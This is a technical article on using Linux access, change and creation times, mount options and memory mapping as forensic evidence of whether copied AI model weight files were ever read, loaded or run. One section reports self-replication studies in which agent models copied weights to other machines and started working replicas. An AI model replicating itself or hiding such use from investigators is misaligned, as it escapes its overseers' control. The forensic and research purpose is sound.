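# File access metadata as evidence that copied weight files were read

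## What it means to copy, open, read and load a weight file

A weight file, or checkpoint, holds the parameters of a trained AI model, which are the numbers, often many billions of them, that the model computes with. Developers of large models usually split the parameters over several files called shards. Anyone who has all the weight files, a few small configuration files and suitable software can run the model without the developer's help or knowledge. So when a copy of the weights turns up on a machine where nobody expected it, investigators want to know whether anyone used it, as well as how it got there.

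Most servers that run large models use Linux, and the information Linux keeps about files may help show whether copied weight files were read. The kernel, the core program that manages files and memory for other programs, records the times of certain file accesses, keeps recently used file contents in memory, and tracks which files each running program has open. It does this to keep the machine working rather than to provide evidence, and how useful these records are as evidence varies.

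Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters of 2 bytes each, so its weights take up 140 GB, split into 30 shards of about 4.7 GB. At 10:00 on a Monday, someone copies all the shards to a second machine, an ordinary Linux server with default settings. (The copy would take minutes at least, but this example treats it as instantaneous.) Some days later, an investigator finds the directory that holds the copies.

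### A ladder of claims

"Someone used the copy" can mean several things, and the evidence needed differs for each. From weakest to strongest:

1. **The copy exists.** A scheduled job puts the 30 shards on the disk, and no program touches them again.
2. **A program opened it.** A script opens each shard to check that it has permission to read, then closes it without fetching a byte.
3. **A program read some of its bytes.** A utility that identifies file types looks at the first few kilobytes of a shard and stops there.
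4. **A program read all of its bytes.** A checksum tool works through the whole 140 GB to confirm that the copy matches the original. Every weight passes through memory, and the tool keeps only a short fingerprint of each shard.
5. **A program loaded the weights.** An inference server, the kind of program that answers requests with a model, places the weights in the memory of its graphics processors in a form it can compute with. Its owner shuts it down before a request arrives.
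6. **The model ran.** Someone sends the server a greeting and gets a reply.

A copying program has to open the new file to write it, so "opened" here means that some program opened the copy for reading after the copying finished.

Ordinarily, each claim implies the ones before it. An investigator who can prove that the model ran from the copied files does not need to show separately that a program opened them. Conversely, proof that no program ever opened the copied files would rule out every later claim. That is much harder to prove, because it requires a record that would certainly have included any opening.

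The implications near the top have exceptions, because a model can run without any one machine reading all 140 GB. Some programs fetch weights only as they need them, and some models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one word, so a model can give a short answer before its program has read every part of every shard. A large model may also run across two machines, each of which reads only its share.

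The hardest distinction to make from file records alone is between reading every byte and loading the weights. The kernel's role in a read ends once it hands over the bytes. A checksum tool and an inference server may request the same 30 files in the same order and differ only in what they then do in their own memory. Evidence of loading therefore has to come at least partly from other sources, such as which program made the request, how much memory it held, and whether a graphics processor was busy. Investigators can add to the difficulty themselves, because identifying the files by checksum requires a full read of the copy.

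### What self-replication studies count as a copy that works

Research on AI self-replication depends on the same distinction. It examines whether an AI agent, meaning a language model connected to software that lets it carry out commands, can set up a working copy of a model on another machine. Weight files do nothing unless a program loads them, so the researchers needed a criterion closer to loading than to copying.

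Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, define self-replication as the autonomous creation of a "running, separated copy" with the same functions as the original, and they explicitly exclude mere copy-and-paste. They gave each of 32 AI systems ten trials and allotted it a target machine (in practice an isolated container on a laboratory server). They counted transferring the files, starting the model's server and starting the agent program as separate milestones. A trial succeeded only if both the model server and the agent program were running on the target and the agent replied to a tester's greeting. By that standard, 11 of the 32 systems replicated at least once. Three of the models tested have 70.6 billion parameters, almost exactly the size in the running example.

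The word "separated" matters as much as "running" because a machine can answer questions without having loaded any weights, if a program on it forwards each question to a model elsewhere. Pan and colleagues mainly chose models with downloadable weights for this reason. If the model had been available only through a company's servers, the supposed replica would have stopped working whenever those servers did. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a similar definition, a "complete, functional replica" that includes the model's weights. However, its replication milestone counts newly launched instances of a service, and the systems scored on it include Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, whose weights the agents had no means of copying. A new instance there is a running service with no new weight files behind it, whereas an investigator starts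 with copied weight files and has to determine whether they were read.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation Palisade Research, gives the clearest figures on copies that never ran. A run counted as a success only if the replica produced output for a prompt. The paper separately counts runs in which the agent got the weights onto the target and runs in which it launched vLLM, a widely used inference server. Six of the models tested are available only through their developers' servers and could not copy themselves, so they worked with the weights of an open model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which take up about 119 GB.

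| Model acting as agent | Weights on the target | Server launched | Model answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32 | 26 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 | 34 | 29 |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 22 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29 | 12 | 12 |
| Total | 146 | 77 | 49 |

Agents got the weights onto the target in 146 runs, but the model answered in only 49 of them, about a third. In 69 of the 146, including all 20 of GPT-5's, the agent never launched a server. These were laboratory runs by particular agents, so the proportion can't be used to estimate how often copies found in the wild have been idle. The runs do show that a complete-looking set of weights on a machine with suitable hardware is weak evidence that the model ran, even when the agent that put it there had running the model as its whole task.

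The 28 runs that launched a server but got no answer are harder to place on the ladder, because the milestones do not show how far the server got. It can fail before opening a single shard (for example, because a software library is missing), partway through loading because memory runs out, or after loading everything. Of Claude Opus 4.5's 26 launches, 20 got no answer, and each of those copies could be anywhere from "exists" to "loaded".

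In a minority of the successful runs, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public repository of models, instead of copying them from the first machine. Air and colleagues could see this in their logs, but on an unobserved machine, a running model and a directory of weight files do not prove that the model came from those files, because the server may have loaded another set.

Both teams confirmed that a copy was running by sending it a request and getting an answer. An investigator who arrives days later usually finds no running server to query and has to work from the disk, any logs that someone had arranged to keep, and perhaps the contents of memory if the machine has stayed on.

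### How Linux represents a file

On disk, a file's name and contents are separate, joined by a record called the inode. According to the Linux manual page *inode(7)* (2025), the inode holds the file's size, owner, permissions and timestamps, and a count of the names that point to it. Each inode has a number that is unique within its filesystem, the organised body of files on one disk or partition. A hard link is a second name for the same inode, so opening it opens the original file, and both names share one set of timestamps. A copy has its own inode and timestamps.

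An investigator who finds what looks like a second set of weights on the same disk should compare the inode numbers first. If they match, there is no copy, and any recorded access may come from normal use of the original under its other name. The 30 shards in the running example cannot be hard links to the originals, because they are on a different machine and hard links cannot cross between filesystems.

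Three timestamps matter most. The access time (atime) is the time of the last access that the system recorded, which may not be the most recent access. The modification time (mtime) is when the contents last changed. The change time (ctime) updates when either the contents or the inode's information changes, so changing a shard's owner updates its ctime but not its mtime. Some filesystems also store a creation time, including ext4, a common Linux filesystem (Thierry and Müller, 2022, *A Systematic Approach to Understanding MACB Timestamps on Unix-like Systems*).

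Before a program can read a file, it must request that the kernel open it. If the request succeeds, the kernel returns a file descriptor, or file handle, which the Linux man-pages' *open(2)* defines as a small whole number that points to an entry in the table of open files for that process (a running program). The program then passes that number to the kernel with each read request. Opening and reading are separate requests and affect the inode differently. Under POSIX, the standard that Linux largely follows, opening an existing file for reading changes none of the timestamps, while reading marks the access time for an update, as Thierry and Müller set out. The script in the second claim of the ladder would therefore leave the access times of all 30 shards unchanged. A read request that returned nothing would also leave them unchanged, since only a read of more than zero bytes marks the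 access time for an update.

When a program reads a file, the kernel usually also keeps the contents in the page cache, a part of main memory divided into small blocks called pages, so that a second read need not go back to the disk. Writing fills the cache too. According to the Linux kernel documentation, data written to a file goes into the page cache first and reaches the disk later. Just after 10:00 on Monday, the second machine may therefore hold much of the new copy in memory even though no program has read it. Some programs avoid the cache with direct I/O, which moves data between the disk and the program's own memory, but the Linux kernel documentation's *Page Cache* treats this as an exception.

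Programs that load weights often use another method, memory mapping, or mmap. The program asks the kernel to attach the file to its address space, the range of memory addresses it can use, and then treats the file's contents as if they were already in memory. If the program accesses a page that is not yet in its page table, the kernel's list of where each of the program's pages is, the processor interrupts the program with a page fault and the kernel supplies the page. The program can therefore read all 4.7 GB of the shard without issuing an ordinary read request. It can also close its file handle as soon as the mapping exists. The mapping remains valid, according to the Linux man-pages' *mmap(2)*, so a process with no open handle on a shard may still be using it. According to the same manual, mapping a file "may or may not" update its access time.

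Finally, mounting a filesystem attaches it to the machine's directory tree, and the administrator can set options when doing so. Some of these options control access time updates. Thierry and Müller describe mount options as a filter that determines whether the inode gets a new access time when a program's read calls for one. Administrators limit these updates mainly for speed, because otherwise every read of a file could cause a write to the disk.

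### Which inode a copy marks

To copy a file, a program reads the original and writes the copy, but it does not read the copy. If the mount option on the first machine allows access-time updates, the access times of the original 30 shards change to Monday 10:00, which gives an investigator with access to that machine some evidence of when the copying took place.

A copy has an access time even before anyone reads it, because every new inode gets one. Thierry and Müller tested how operations affect timestamps by noting a file's timestamps, waiting about a second, carrying out an operation, waiting again and comparing. They found that cp, the standard Linux copying command, set all of a new copy's timestamps to the current time. In the running example, each of the 30 new inodes would have Monday 10:00 as its access, modification and change time. That access time would come from the file's creation,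 so it would not be evidence that anyone had read the copy.

Other software sets timestamps differently. The copying function behind GNOME's file manager, a common graphical desktop tool, kept the original's modification time and set new values for the other timestamps. Moving a file from one disk to another, which copies it and then deletes the original, kept both the modification time and the access time. A shard moved this way could show an access time from the week before the copy was made. That time would record a read of the original, on a different disk and perhaps by a different person.

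An access time later than the copying would be a usable sign that the copied files were read. If a server loads the shards on Tuesday, their access times may still stay at Monday 10:00, depending on the mount option and how the server fetches the bytes.

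## Access times under strictatime, relatime and noatime

When a read can trigger an access time update, the mount option determines whether the kernel stores the new time. Under strictatime, the kernel stores the current time at every such read. Under noatime, it never does, so the access time stays as it was when the file was created unless a program sets it explicitly. Under relatime, the default, the kernel updates the access time only if the file meets certain conditions.

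Write A for the access time stored in the inode, M for the modification time, C for the change time and t for the time of the read. The kernel sets A to t if at least one of these conditions holds:

- M ≥ A: the contents last changed at or after the stored access time.
- C ≥ A: the inode last changed at or after the stored access time.
- t − A ≥ 24 hours: the stored access time is at least a day old.

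If none of the relatime conditions holds, the read succeeds without changing the file's timestamps. Ge's *fs/inode*, a commit that tidied the return type of the function that checks these conditions, shows the whole test in a few lines of code. The 24-hour condition compares whole seconds, so a read can update the access time up to a second before 24 hours have passed.

If a program creates and writes a small file, such as a model's configuration, within a single tick of the kernel's clock, the file's three timestamps are identical. The first read then updates the access time only because the conditions for an update include equality. The source code comments left this unclear until Kitt (2023), in *[PATCH] Update relatime comments to include equality*, explained it.

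On a live machine, /proc/mounts lists the mount options in effect. The configuration file /etc/fstab is less reliable because relatime can be in effect without being listed there. Red Hat's *Why are filesystems mounted with the relatime option?* includes an example in which /etc/fstab lists only "defaults" but /proc/mounts shows relatime for the same filesystem. A disk image contains /etc/fstab but not /proc/mounts, which the kernel generates while it runs.

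### Why the default skips most reads

Corbet (2007) explained in *Once upon atime* that, with strict access times, even a read that the kernel could serve entirely from the page cache leads to a disk write. Ingo Molnar, a kernel developer, called access time updates "by far the biggest IO performance deficiency that Linux has today". Turning them off with noatime solved that problem but broke some programs. Some mail readers compared a mailbox's access and modification times to detect unread mail, and clean-up tools used access times to find and delete temporary files that had not been used for a while.

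In 2006, Henson's *[PATCH] relative atime* introduced relatime with only the conditions on M and C. That was enough for the mail readers, which needed to check whether anyone had read a file since it last changed. It didn't help the clean-up tools, because a file that never changed would keep the date of its first read forever. Linus Torvalds, who leads kernel development, suggested also updating any access time more than about a day old. Garrett added this condition in *Allow relatime to update atime once a day* and argued that it made relatime a plausible default for Linux distributions. Garrett's *Make relatime default* made it the kernel's default in 2009, with Linux 2.6.30.

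Under relatime, the access time still shows whether a program has read a file since it last changed and roughly which day a program last read it, which is about as much as mail readers and clean-up tools need. Weight files rarely change once they are in place, so reading one usually updates its access time only if the recorded time is at least a day old.

### One shard under each option

Suppose the copying program creates one of the 30 shards, a 4.7 GB file, at 10:00:00 on Monday and writes its last bytes at 10:00:05. The shard then has an access time of 10:00:00 and modification and change times of 10:00:05. At 10:20 an administrator computes a checksum (a hash) of it. An inference server loads the shard at 11:00, then twice on Tuesday, at 10:10 after a restart and again at 10:30. All these programs use ordinary read requests. Many loaders use memory mapping instead, for which the timing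 of access-time updates is different.

| Event | Access time under strictatime | Under relatime | Under noatime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy finished, Mon 10:00:05 | Mon 10:00:00 | Mon 10:00:00 | Mon 10:00:00 |
| Checksum, Mon 10:20 | Mon 10:20 | Mon 10:20 | Mon 10:00:00 |
| Load, Mon 11:00 | Mon 11:00 | Mon 10:20 | Mon 10:00:00 |
| Load, Tue 10:10 | Tue 10:10 | Mon 10:20 | Mon 10:00:00 |
| Load, Tue 10:30 | Tue 10:30 | Tue 10:30 | Mon 10:00:00 |

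Under relatime, the checksum updates the shard's access time because the stored value (10:00:00) is earlier than the shard's last change (10:00:05). The new access time is later than both M and C, so another read updates it only if it is at least 24 hours old. Reads at 11:00 and on Tuesday at 10:10 leave the access time unchanged because it is 40 minutes old at the first and 23 hours and 50 minutes old at the second. A read on Tuesday at 10:30 updates it because it is then 24 hours and 10 minutes old.

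An investigator who looks at the shard at 10:20 on Tuesday therefore finds the time of the checksum, which did not load the weights, and no sign of the two loads that followed. This is probably common, because people often verify large files right after copying them, and relatime always records the first read after a copy. Strictatime would have recorded each load but kept only the latest, since the inode stores only one access time.

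Changing a file's permissions or name also affects which reads the kernel records. Suppose someone changes the shard's permissions with chmod at 10:45 on Monday. This sets C to 10:45, which is later than the stored access time of 10:20, so the kernel records the 11:00 load. Tuesday's loads come 23 hours and 10 minutes and 23 hours and 30 minutes after the new access time, so the kernel records neither. The final value is Monday 11:00 instead of Tuesday 10:30. Renaming the shard at 10:45 would have the same effect. Some download tools routinely write to a temporary name and rename the finished file, but the rename usually comes before the first read and makes no difference.

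### How well tests support the rule

Kernel developers have an automated test of the mount options, Oracle's *FS QA Test No. generic/003* (2014). On a relatime filesystem, the script writes a small file, waits a second and reads it, and the test fails unless the access time changes. The script then reads the file again, and the test fails if any timestamp changes. It also checks that a read under noatime leaves the access time unchanged, that two successive reads of the same file each update the access time after a remount with strictatime, and that renaming a file changes only its ctime. The script never waits a day, so it doesn't test relatime's 24-hour condition.

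Thierry and Müller's study, presented at the digital forensics conference DFRWS EU 2022, covers many more operations. They tested Ubuntu 20.04.3 with Linux 5.10 and the ext4 filesystem, along with OpenBSD, FreeBSD and macOS. Their software compared timestamps before and after each operation and checked that each timestamp POSIX requires to change fell between the operation's start and end.

Of the 279 tests, 187 checked compliance with POSIX, including 177 on behaviour that the standard makes mandatory. The remaining 92 tests covered edge cases and behaviour that users would expect but POSIX does not specify. Linux passed 163 of the 177 mandatory tests, FreeBSD 161, OpenBSD 156 and macOS 142. All 14 of Linux's failures involved either the standard input and output streams or programs that abort after a write, so they are irrelevant to finished weight files.

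For an investigator, the most useful result is the table of what each operation does to each timestamp. These are the Linux results for the operations most likely to matter with copied weights:

| Operation | Modification time | Access time | Change time | Creation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Unchanged | Now | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Copy to a new file with cp | Now | Now | Now | Now |
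| Copy over an existing file with cp | Now | Unchanged | Now | Unchanged |
| Rename, or move within a filesystem | Unchanged | Unchanged | Now | Unchanged |
| Move to another filesystem with mv | From the original | From the original | Now | Now |

For the copies and the move to another filesystem, the table describes the resulting file, not the original. Access times are easy to misread when someone copies new shards over old ones with the same names, because each new shard keeps the inode and access time of the file it replaced.

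Thierry and Müller ran their main Linux tests with strictatime because they needed a system that would not skip updates. The "Read" row therefore shows the update a read should trigger, which an ordinary machine may not store. The other rows also hold under relatime, because the relatime check does not apply to creating a file, writing to it or explicitly setting its timestamps.

On Linux, following a symbolic link, a small file that holds the path of another file, updates the link's own access time. Model directories sometimes consist of such links to shards stored elsewhere, so a program that opens a shard through its link can change the link's access time without reading any of the shard. But a detailed directory listing, which displays where each link points, can have the same effect. The relatime option also filters access time updates to links, as it does for other files.

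### What a relatime value proves

A read is recordable if it would have updated the access time under strictatime. We assume here that relatime was in force throughout, and define T as the later of the modification time M and the change time C. In practice T is nearly always C, because a change to the contents updates both.

If A is at or before T, no recordable read has happened since T. At the first recordable read after T, the stored access time would have been at or before T, so the read would have passed the test and set A to its own time, which is later than T. Reads never move A backwards, so A would still be later than T.

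If A is later than T, a program read the file at A. Any number of programs could have read it again during the next 24 hours without changing A. After that, the next recordable read would have replaced A, so no recordable read happened between A + 24 hours and the inspection.

If A is less than 24 hours later than T, the read at A was the first recordable one since T. The kernel would have recorded any earlier read, and the resulting access time would have blocked further updates for 24 hours. In the days after a copy, a relatime access time is therefore often the time of the first read, although most tools label it as the last access.

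Suppose an investigator examines the shard at noon on Friday and finds C at Monday 10:00:05. If A is Monday 10:20, there were no recordable reads between the end of the copying and 10:20 on Monday, or after 10:20 on Tuesday. The shard could have been read during the 24 hours in between without changing A. If A is Tuesday 10:30, a program read the shard then, and recordable reads from Wednesday 10:30 onwards are excluded. But Tuesday 10:30 is more than 24 hours after the last change, so it may have replaced an earlier value, as it did in the worked timeline, and the shard could also have been read on Monday.

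Changes to the inode weaken these conclusions by moving T forward. If the owner of the shard changes on Thursday, an access time of Monday 10:20 excludes only reads since Thursday. The investigator can rule out earlier reads only by reconstructing what happened before then. On filesystems that store a creation time, an access time equal to it means that no recordable read has ever taken place, because a new file's first recordable read always passes the test, whatever happens to its ctime later. In the running example, this would be the strongest evidence available from timestamps that the copy was not read.

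Access times under any of these mount options do not show when use of the weights ended. A server that loads the weights at 11:00 on Monday can answer requests from memory for months without reading the files again.

### When the conditions do not hold

Most of the ways the conditions can fail leave reads unrecorded, and few produce an access time without a read. An access time later than C is therefore better evidence that the file was read than an earlier access time is that it wasn't.

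Mount options can change, and the inode does not store which option applied at each read. If the second machine used noatime until Tuesday night and relatime afterwards, the shard would still have its original access time on Wednesday morning, despite a checksum and three loads. A period of strictatime does less harm, since it only removes the guarantee that a value within 24 hours of T marks the first read. Checking one mount may not be enough. Hellwig, in *[PATCH] remove update_atime*, made it possible to apply noatime per mount, so a filesystem mounted in two places can record reads through one path and not through the other. Individual files can also carry a no-update marker, according to the Kernel Hackers Manual's *TOUCH_ATIME(9)* (2018).

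Copying tools that preserve timestamps can restore an old access time (A) or modification time (M), but not an old change time (C), because setting A or M always sets C to the current time, as Thierry and Müller found. A shard copied on Monday with last week's access time therefore has a ctime of Monday, and its first read still updates A. Inferring a read of the copy from an access time later than its ctime can fail if the two machines' clocks disagree. Suppose the first machine's clock is an hour fast and a program there reads the original just before the copying. The tool could then give the new shard an access time of nearly 11:00 and a ctime of 10:00:05, which would look like a read of the copy. A modification time from a fast clock can instead hide reads of the copy. Until the second machine's clock catches up with M, every read updates A, but A stays earlier than M. When M is later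 than C, the investigator should compare A with C alone.

A read-only mount records no accesses, even when it is also mounted with strictatime, and Oracle's script checks for this. Read-only snapshots on Btrfs, a Linux filesystem that can preserve its state at a given moment, don't record accesses either, so a server that loads shards from one records no new access time there or on the live copy. But each snapshot keeps the access times as they stood when it was made, so a machine that takes a snapshot every night may hold a series of access times for a shard, while the live inode has only the latest.

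Containers, which package a program with its files, often use an overlay filesystem. This combines several directory trees, called layers, into one, with a writable upper layer over lower layers that hold the packaged files. Brown's *Overlay Filesystem* lists several departures from POSIX, including that reading a file on a lower layer does not update its access time. Weights packaged into the container's image normally sit on a lower layer, so the server inside can load them every day without changing their access times. If a program in the container changes the permissions of such a shard, the overlay normally copies the whole file to the upper layer first, and later reads go to that copy. An investigator may then find a second 4.7 GB shard that was created unintentionally. Weights in a host directory that the administrator has attached directly to the container bypass the overlay, so the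 host directory's own mount options apply.

A program can open a file with the O_NOATIME flag so that reading it does not update the access time. Barros, in *[PATCH] O_NOATIME support*, introduced the flag so that backups would not change access times. Only the file's owner or a sufficiently privileged user may set it. greatroar (2022), in *setflags_linux.go*, shows that the backup program restic tries to set the flag on the files it reads. A nightly backup with the flag set could read all 140 GB and leave every access time unchanged. This helps an investigator looking for reads by other programs, because the backup does not use up the one update that relatime allows per day. The flag may have no effect on NFS network storage, where the server maintains access times, according to the Linux manual text quoted in Samba's *O_NOATIME ?*. For shards on such storage, the settings and clock of the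 storage server matter as well as those of the machine that ran the model.

The investigator's own work can overwrite the evidence. Displaying a file's timestamps does not read its contents, but computing a checksum does. A checksum on Friday would replace Tuesday's access time with Friday's, so the investigator needs to record the timestamps of all 30 shards first.

### Lazytime and disk images

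The kernel keeps an in-memory copy of each inode it is using and records a new access time there first. It normally updates the copy on disk soon after, with a default delay of about 30 seconds. A separate mount option, lazytime, allows a much longer delay. It affects when changed timestamps reach the disk, while strictatime, relatime and noatime determine whether a read changes the access time at all. Any of these three can be combined with lazytime, and Garcia (2025), in *mount option lazytime is independent of strictatime/relatime/noatime*, asked the manual's maintainers to make this clear.

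According to Ts'o's *vfs*, with lazytime the kernel keeps new access, modification and change times only in memory until something else in the inode changes, a program asks for data to be saved to disk, or the kernel is about to drop the inode from memory. Google's *FS QA Test No. 622* (2021) checks these cases and one more, the expiry of a time limit, which is 24 hours by default. If the machine crashes before any of these occurs, the new times are lost.

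The access time shown on a live system can therefore differ from the one in its disk image. Suppose the filesystem with the shard uses relatime and lazytime, and nothing triggers an early write. The kernel records the time of Monday's 10:20 checksum read in memory and writes it to disk when the time limit expires, shortly after 10:20 on Tuesday. The load at 10:30 on Tuesday then changes the access time again, but only in memory. At 11:00 someone cuts the power and images the disk. A command run at 10:59 would have shown Tuesday 10:30, but the image shows Monday 10:20. Under the inference above, that value excludes any recordable read after 10:20 on Tuesday, so an examiner would wrongly rule out the 10:30 load.

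After a sudden loss of power, the excluded period is shorter. Any update more than 24 hours old should have reached the disk, so the image still excludes recordable reads between A + 24 hours and 24 hours before the power cut. That leaves nothing in this example, but it may leave most of the period for a copy that has been on the machine for weeks. An orderly shutdown writes the pending timestamps to disk but discards the other contents of memory. Recording the timestamps while the machine is still running preserves them without discarding the rest of memory.

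On older kernels the delay could exceed 24 hours. Biggers fixed a fault on XFS, another common filesystem, that had stopped lazytime timestamps from being written to disk when the 24-hour limit expired or when a program asked for everything to be saved. Czerner, in *fs*, fixed a case on ext4 in which a crash could leave the old time on disk indefinitely. It is therefore worth establishing the kernel version when examining an image from a machine that used lazytime.

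### Changes in Linux 7.0

Kernel developers merged a rework of the code that updates timestamps on 9 February 2026, for Linux 7.0, according to the change log in the Linux kernel's *kernel/linux.git/fs/inode.c, branch v7.0.14* (2026). The rework was meant to let programs write to files with direct I/O without waiting for a timestamp update, so it concerned writes more than reads. The main patch, Hellwig's *fs* (2026), separates the code that sets access times from the code that sets modification and change times. It leaves the relatime test as it was and changes only what the kernel does once an update is due.

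Reports since the merge give little reason to think that the behaviour for weight files has changed. The kernel test robot's *[linus:master] [fs] 761475268f* (2026) flagged a data race, in which two processors accessed the same timestamp without coordination. It had detected the equivalent race, under a different function name, in 32 of 200 runs before the patch, compared with 34 of 200 after it. Raghav (2026), in *[PATCH] fs*, corrected a fault that made some writes slower under lazytime. That fault affected modification and change times, and if anything would have caused them to be written to disk sooner.

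*test-fdutimensat failures after 7.0.6-200.fc44.x86_64 kernel update* (Funk, 2026) describes an access time that changed when it should not have. Funk ran a standard software test 100 times on a Btrfs filesystem under Linux 7.0.6, and it failed 86 times. The test sets the modification time of a symbolic link and tells the kernel to leave the access time alone, but the access time changed to the current time. In another directory on the same filesystem, the test passed all 100 times. Funk suspected the rework but reported little familiarity with the code, and wrote a week later that the failure had not recurred. The cause remains unknown, and the test explicitly changes a link's timestamps rather than reading an ordinary file. If a case depends on a single access time from a machine with this combination of kernel and filesystem, an investigator can repeat the relevant operations on a scratch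 file under the same kernel to check whether the access time behaves as expected.

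## Memory-mapped loading and other ways of reading weights

Every load in the timeline above used ordinary read requests. Many programs that run models map the weight files into memory instead, which changes how often Linux checks whether to update the access time. The kernel makes about 4,700 checks when a program reads a 4.7 GB shard in 1 MB requests, but only one when the program maps the whole shard.

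### A mapped load, step by step

Suppose the inference server on the second machine maps one of the 30 shards and copies its weights to a graphics processor.

1. **Open.** The server opens the shard, which does not change the access time.
2. **Map.** The server passes the handle to mmap. The kernel reserves a range of addresses as long as the file and normally fetches none of the contents yet. This is when it checks the access time.
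3. **Close.** The server can now close the handle.
4. **Fault.** The server touches a page for the first time, and the kernel supplies it from the page cache, or from the disk if the cache does not have it.
5. **Copy to the accelerator.** The server copies each tensor (an array of weights) to the graphics processor's memory. This copying causes most of the page faults. The server can then remove the mapping.

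The kernel starts an access time update for a read in a function called file_accessed, then applies the mount option. In Linux 6.19's *linux/mm/filemap.c*, the general routine for creating a mapping calls file_accessed once, but the routine that handles page faults never calls it. Another routine in that file handles writes to a shared mapping and updates the modification and change times, so only reads through a mapping go unrecorded.

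Some filesystems have their own mapping routines, but the common ones work the same way. Stoakes (2026), in *mm*, documents a newer form of the interface with an example from ext4 that calls file_accessed. The patch *fs/xfs* shows that the XFS routine makes the same call. The behaviour dates back to at least July 2002, when a developer wrote on the mailing list of glibc, the C library that most Linux programs use, that Linux "modifies atime when it's mapped" (glibc's *Re* (2002)).

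The kernel calls file_accessed at the end of each ordinary read request. For direct I/O, the general routine calls it before the data moves, so a direct read that fails can still update the access time. XFS follows the same order in *xfs file*. Under strictatime, the access time marks roughly the end of a load made with ordinary requests but the start of a mapped load.

In the code, a read that returns no data can still reach file_accessed, contrary to what the previous sections assumed. This happens when a program requests more than zero bytes starting at the end of the file. A request for zero bytes leaves the access time alone. The difference rarely matters for weights, since a program that gets to the end of a shard has usually read the rest of it.

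The timeline for the shard would look the same if the server had mapped it for each load, because each load would have created a new mapping. The results differ when a load straddles the 24-hour limit. Suppose the stored access time is Monday 10:20 and the server starts loading the shard from slow storage at 10:19 on Tuesday, taking two minutes. If it uses ordinary read requests, the first one to finish after 10:20 updates the access time. If it maps the file, the kernel checks the access time at 10:19, when it is still less than 24 hours old, and the load doesn't update it.

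### Updates without reads, and reads without updates

The kernel checks whether to update the access time when a program creates the mapping, so the time can change even if the program reads nothing. A script that maps all 30 shards and exits can leave 30 new access times. A more likely case is a tool that lists the tensors in a safetensors file, Hugging Face's widely used format for weights. The list is in a header at the start of the file. A tool that reads it through a mapping needs only the pages that contain the header, out of about 1.1 million 4 KB pages in the shard, but it affects the access time in the same way as a full load.

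An attempt to map a file can update its access time even if the mapping fails. Stoakes warns filesystem developers that an error can occur after the kernel has called the filesystem's routine, and in the ext4 example, that routine has already called file_accessed by then.

Disk activity does not prove that a program used the weights. According to the Linux man-pages, mapping a file with the `MAP_POPULATE` option makes the kernel read the file ahead of any page fault. The kernel may therefore read a whole shard from disk even if the program crashes before accessing it.

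Once a program has mapped a file, it can keep reading through the mapping without updating the access time. This is a more serious problem for an investigator who wants to rule out use. Suppose a server has 128 GB of main memory and no graphics processor, and runs the 140 GB model directly from mappings. The model uses all its parameters for every token (a word or part of one), and main memory can't hold them all at once, so the kernel must fetch at least 12 GB from the disk for each token. The server could run the model this way all week, and the access times would still be no later than when it mapped the shards.

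Developers noticed the problem long before anyone ran language models this way. Drepper (2002), in *Re*, quoted Roland McGrath, another glibc developer, who imagined a process reading new data through a mapping it had made a year earlier, after another program had written to the file. The access time would then be earlier than the modification time, so anyone comparing them would wrongly conclude that nobody had read the new data. McGrath thought this made access times "pretty useless" where programs might read through mappings.

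People seldom change weight files in place, but it can happen if someone copies new shards over old ones while a server still has the old files mapped. The inodes stay the same, so the server's mappings now refer to files with new contents. The Linux manual does not specify whether a private mapping, one whose changes stay within the process, shows later changes to the file. An investigator should therefore not assume that the server used only the old weights.

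### What the 24-hour inference still shows

The earlier inferences from relatime covered recordable reads, but most reads through a mapping are not recordable. The inferences still hold if they cover both read requests and the creation of mappings. As before, A is the stored access time and T is the later of the modification and change times. The other conditions still apply.

- **If A is later than T,** a program read the file or mapped it at A. Between A + 24 hours and the inspection, no program made a read request or created a mapping. A program with an older mapping could have gone on reading through it.
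- **If A is at or before T,** no program has made a read request or created a mapping since T. Reads through a mapping from before T remain possible. This is unlikely just after a copy, but changing the shard's owner on Thursday moves T to Thursday, and a server may have mapped the shard on Monday.
- **If A equals the creation time,** no program has read the file by either route. The first mapping of a new file passes the relatime test, just as the first read request does.

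Suppose the investigator examines the shard at noon on Friday and finds an access time of Monday 10:20, recorded when the checksum was computed. The server could have mapped the shard at 11:00 on Monday without updating the access time, which was only 40 minutes old, and read through that mapping until Friday. The access time rules out new read requests and new mappings after 10:20 on Tuesday, but not reads through an existing mapping.

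Restarting the machine can close this gap because it ends every process and removes every mapping. If the machine restarted at 03:00 on Wednesday, any program that read the shard afterwards had to make a new read request or a new mapping. Either would have replaced Monday's access time, so no program has read the shard since the restart. A restart at 18:00 on Monday would not help, because the server could have mapped the shard again at 18:05 without changing the access time, which was then less than eight hours old.

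The start time of a process is weaker evidence. A server process that started on Wednesday could not have created its own mapping of the shard without updating the access time, but it may have inherited a mapping from its parent process. According to the Linux manual, mappings are preserved across fork, the system call by which one process creates another. Servers often divide work between a parent and several worker processes, so a worker may have started after the mapping it uses was created.

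### What POSIX requires and what FreeBSD does

The first POSIX specification of mmap had no rule for access times. In October 1994, David Willcox asked the standards committee how seven operations on a mapping, including creating it and reading a page through it, should affect a file's timestamps. The committee answered that the standard did not specify this, which was inconsistent with the standard's general rule that each function's effect on timestamps should be specified. It referred the matter to the standard's sponsor (WG15 (1997)).

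Under the later rule, given in the POSIX Programmer's Manual's *mmap(3p)*, a system may mark the access time for an update at any moment between the creation of the mapping and its removal. The first read or write through the mapping must mark it if the system has not already done so. A system can therefore comply by making only one update per mapping, however long the program reads. It can also make that update after the program has stopped reading, provided it marked the access time by the first reference. On an unfamiliar POSIX system, an access time from a mapping shows that the mapping existed at about that time, but not when the program used the contents.

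Under strictatime, Linux meets the rule by updating the access time before the program can touch a page. Under relatime, if a program maps a shard 23 hours and 50 minutes after the stored access time, the kernel skips the update and doesn't check again when the program first touches a page 20 minutes later. The 6.19 source code has no step that would update the access time at that first reference, although the Linux manual for mmap states that the first reference will do so if nothing has updated it before. The code is better evidence of what the machine did.

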